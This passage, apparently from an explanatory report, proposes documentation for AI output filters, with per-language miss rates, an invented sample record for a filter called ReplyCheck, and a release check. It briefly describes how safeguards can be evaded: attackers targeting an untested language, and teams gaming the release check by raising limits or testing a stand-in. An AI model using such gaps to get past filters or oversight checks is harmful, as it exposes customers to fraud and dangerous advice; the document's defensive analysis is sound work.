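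Testing a system with and without its filter is useful regardless of how people come to trust it. SecureBio found the weak refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra only by testing the model without its classifiers. Developers can't always run such a test, because a supplier may not let them turn off its filters.

Documentation should report miss rates as counts, such as "24 of 300", with separate figures for each language and kind of harm. The experiments with cell images and deception weakly support this. Documentation should also give the false-alarm rate beside the miss rate, so that readers avoid the mistake that was easy to make in the mine experiment.

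The evidence for a "not tested" entry is weaker still. Zhou and colleagues found that specific warnings lowered trust more than general ones, and "not tested in Turkish" is much more specific than "performance may vary". The entry also makes it harder for a supplier to omit a language unnoticed. Suppliers may dislike this, since a competitor that tested no more thoroughly could leave the entry out and look better.

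*MERCI Cards* (2026) proposes a way to keep records current in high-stakes work. After each round of testing, the team issues a versioned card with the configuration, the scores and the decision that followed, even if it released nothing. An engineer can then see that the team tried a low threshold last spring and why they rejected it. An expiry date would add a reason to retest, although a team in a hurry could change the date.

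A starter test set should be small, perhaps 50 cases, and show developers how to collect and label their own. If it were large and public, filter makers could train on it, and developers might run it without collecting cases of their own.

### A sample record for an output filter

Suppose the online shop plans to launch its chatbot in English and German, with an output filter called ReplyCheck from an outside supplier. The filter and all the figures below are invented. The supplier tested ReplyCheck behind the same main model that the shop rents. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

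| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Component | ReplyCheck 2.3, an output filter |
| Purpose | Blocks replies that help with fraud or give dangerous advice about products |
| Configuration | Threshold 0.30, main model version 7 |
| Harmful requests that led to a harmful reply, without the filter | English: 300 of 3,000 (10%). German: 60 of 600 (10%) |
| The same requests, with the filter | English: 24 of 3,000 (0.8%). German: 18 of 600 (3%) |
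| Miss rate | English: 24 of 300, or 8% (5% to 12%). German: 18 of 60, or 30% (19% to 43%) |
| False-alarm rate | English: 40 of 2,000, or 2% (1.4% to 2.7%). German: 30 of 1,000, or 3% (2.0% to 4.3%) |
| Not tested | Card numbers; other languages; conversations of more than 20 messages |
| Shop's own test | English: missed 3 of 50, or 6% (1% to 17%). German: not run |
| Main model's capability | In a separate document |
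| Dates | Tested 2 November 2026. Expires 2 May 2027, or when the filter, threshold or main model changes |

The supplier could truthfully say in its brochure that the chatbot and filter together handled 98.8% of harmful requests safely, because only 42 of the 3,600 led to a harmful reply that got past the filter. A manager who saw only that figure would probably launch in both languages.

To use the record, the shop needs two more numbers, which are how many harmful replies the main model writes and how many the shop is willing to let through. Let b be the number of harmful replies the model writes per million replies, and m the filter's miss rate. Then

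harmful replies that reach customers, per million = b × m

Suppose b is 1,000 in both languages and the shop's limit is 150. In English, the filter would let through about 80 per million, or 120 at the upper end of the interval, which is within the limit. In German, it would let through about 300, or 190 even at the lower end, so the shop should not launch in German with this filter and threshold.

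A single overall miss rate would have hidden the filter's high miss rate in German, which is visible only in the separate figures for each language. Overall, the filter missed 42 of 360 harmful replies, or 11.7%. That suggests 117 misses per million and would seem to justify launching in both languages.

The record would also show that the filter's maker didn't test it on card numbers, so the shop should add a program that finds and removes them before launching the chatbot in either language. The engineers could lower the German threshold and test again, or have staff approve German replies. The manager could still think highly of the chatbot, because the decision depends on the filter's results and not on anyone's general opinion of the product.

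Such a record requires somebody to judge 3,600 replies to harmful requests and another 3,000 harmless replies. If two people each spent half a minute on every reply, they would need 110 hours between them, and they would have to repeat much of the work every six months. It makes sense for the supplier to do this once for all its customers, and for each shop to run only the smaller test on its own traffic.

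### Objections to better documentation

Many people won't read the record. In the German experiment, more than half of the participants seem to have missed a notice one or two sentences long, and a manager with a launch date has less time than they did. So the most important parts of the record should work even if nobody reads them.

One way is to ship ReplyCheck with safe defaults, so that it works only in languages with test results and passes every other conversation to a member of staff. A shop that wanted to use it in Turkish would have to change the setting, and the software could log who changed it. However, staff would have to handle many harmless conversations under the default, so some shops would probably change it on the first day.

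Another way is to add a release check, a program that blocks a launch in a given language unless the record meets four conditions:

1. The versions and threshold in the record match those about to go live.
2. The record has not expired.
3. The shop has run its own test in that language.
4. The upper end of the interval for the miss rate, multiplied by b, is within the shop's limit.

English would pass with 120 harmful replies per million. German would fail the third condition, because the shop has not run its own test, and the fourth, because the upper end of the interval gives 430. The check limits reliance on the filter without changing anyone's trust in it, so it is useful even if disclosure does little to change what people believe.

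A team can still get around a release check, for example by raising the limit until German passes, copying figures from an older record, or testing a stand-in instead of the real filter. A decision log like the one in *MERCI Cards* would at least show who raised the limit and why. A passed check could also create misplaced trust. Zhou and colleagues cite research in which certification raised people's trust in an AI system before they used it and made them less vigilant. The display should therefore show what the check covered and what was left untested alongside the pass result.

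The detail in the record might reassure people too much. An engineer may be impressed by a page of intervals and not notice the 30%. Some reassurance is justified, since a supplier that tests its filter and publishes the results gives buyers a better reason for trust than one that does neither. To limit unjustified reassurance, the record could put the expected number of harmful replies next to the shop's limit. "300 per million, limit 150" is harder to misread as good news than "97% of harmful requests handled safely", although both describe the same German results.

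Attackers could also use a published gap. A fraudster who reads that the filter is untested in Turkish might try Turkish first. The supplier could give the full record only to customers, under a confidentiality agreement, and publish a summary with the overall rates. But a record that goes to thousands of shops will probably leak, so it is safer to make the gap useless to attackers before disclosing it. If the filter passes every Turkish conversation to staff by default, a fraudster gains little from knowing about the gap. If the gap is a high miss rate in a language already in use, the supplier could warn its customers privately and delay publication until they have had time to change their settings.
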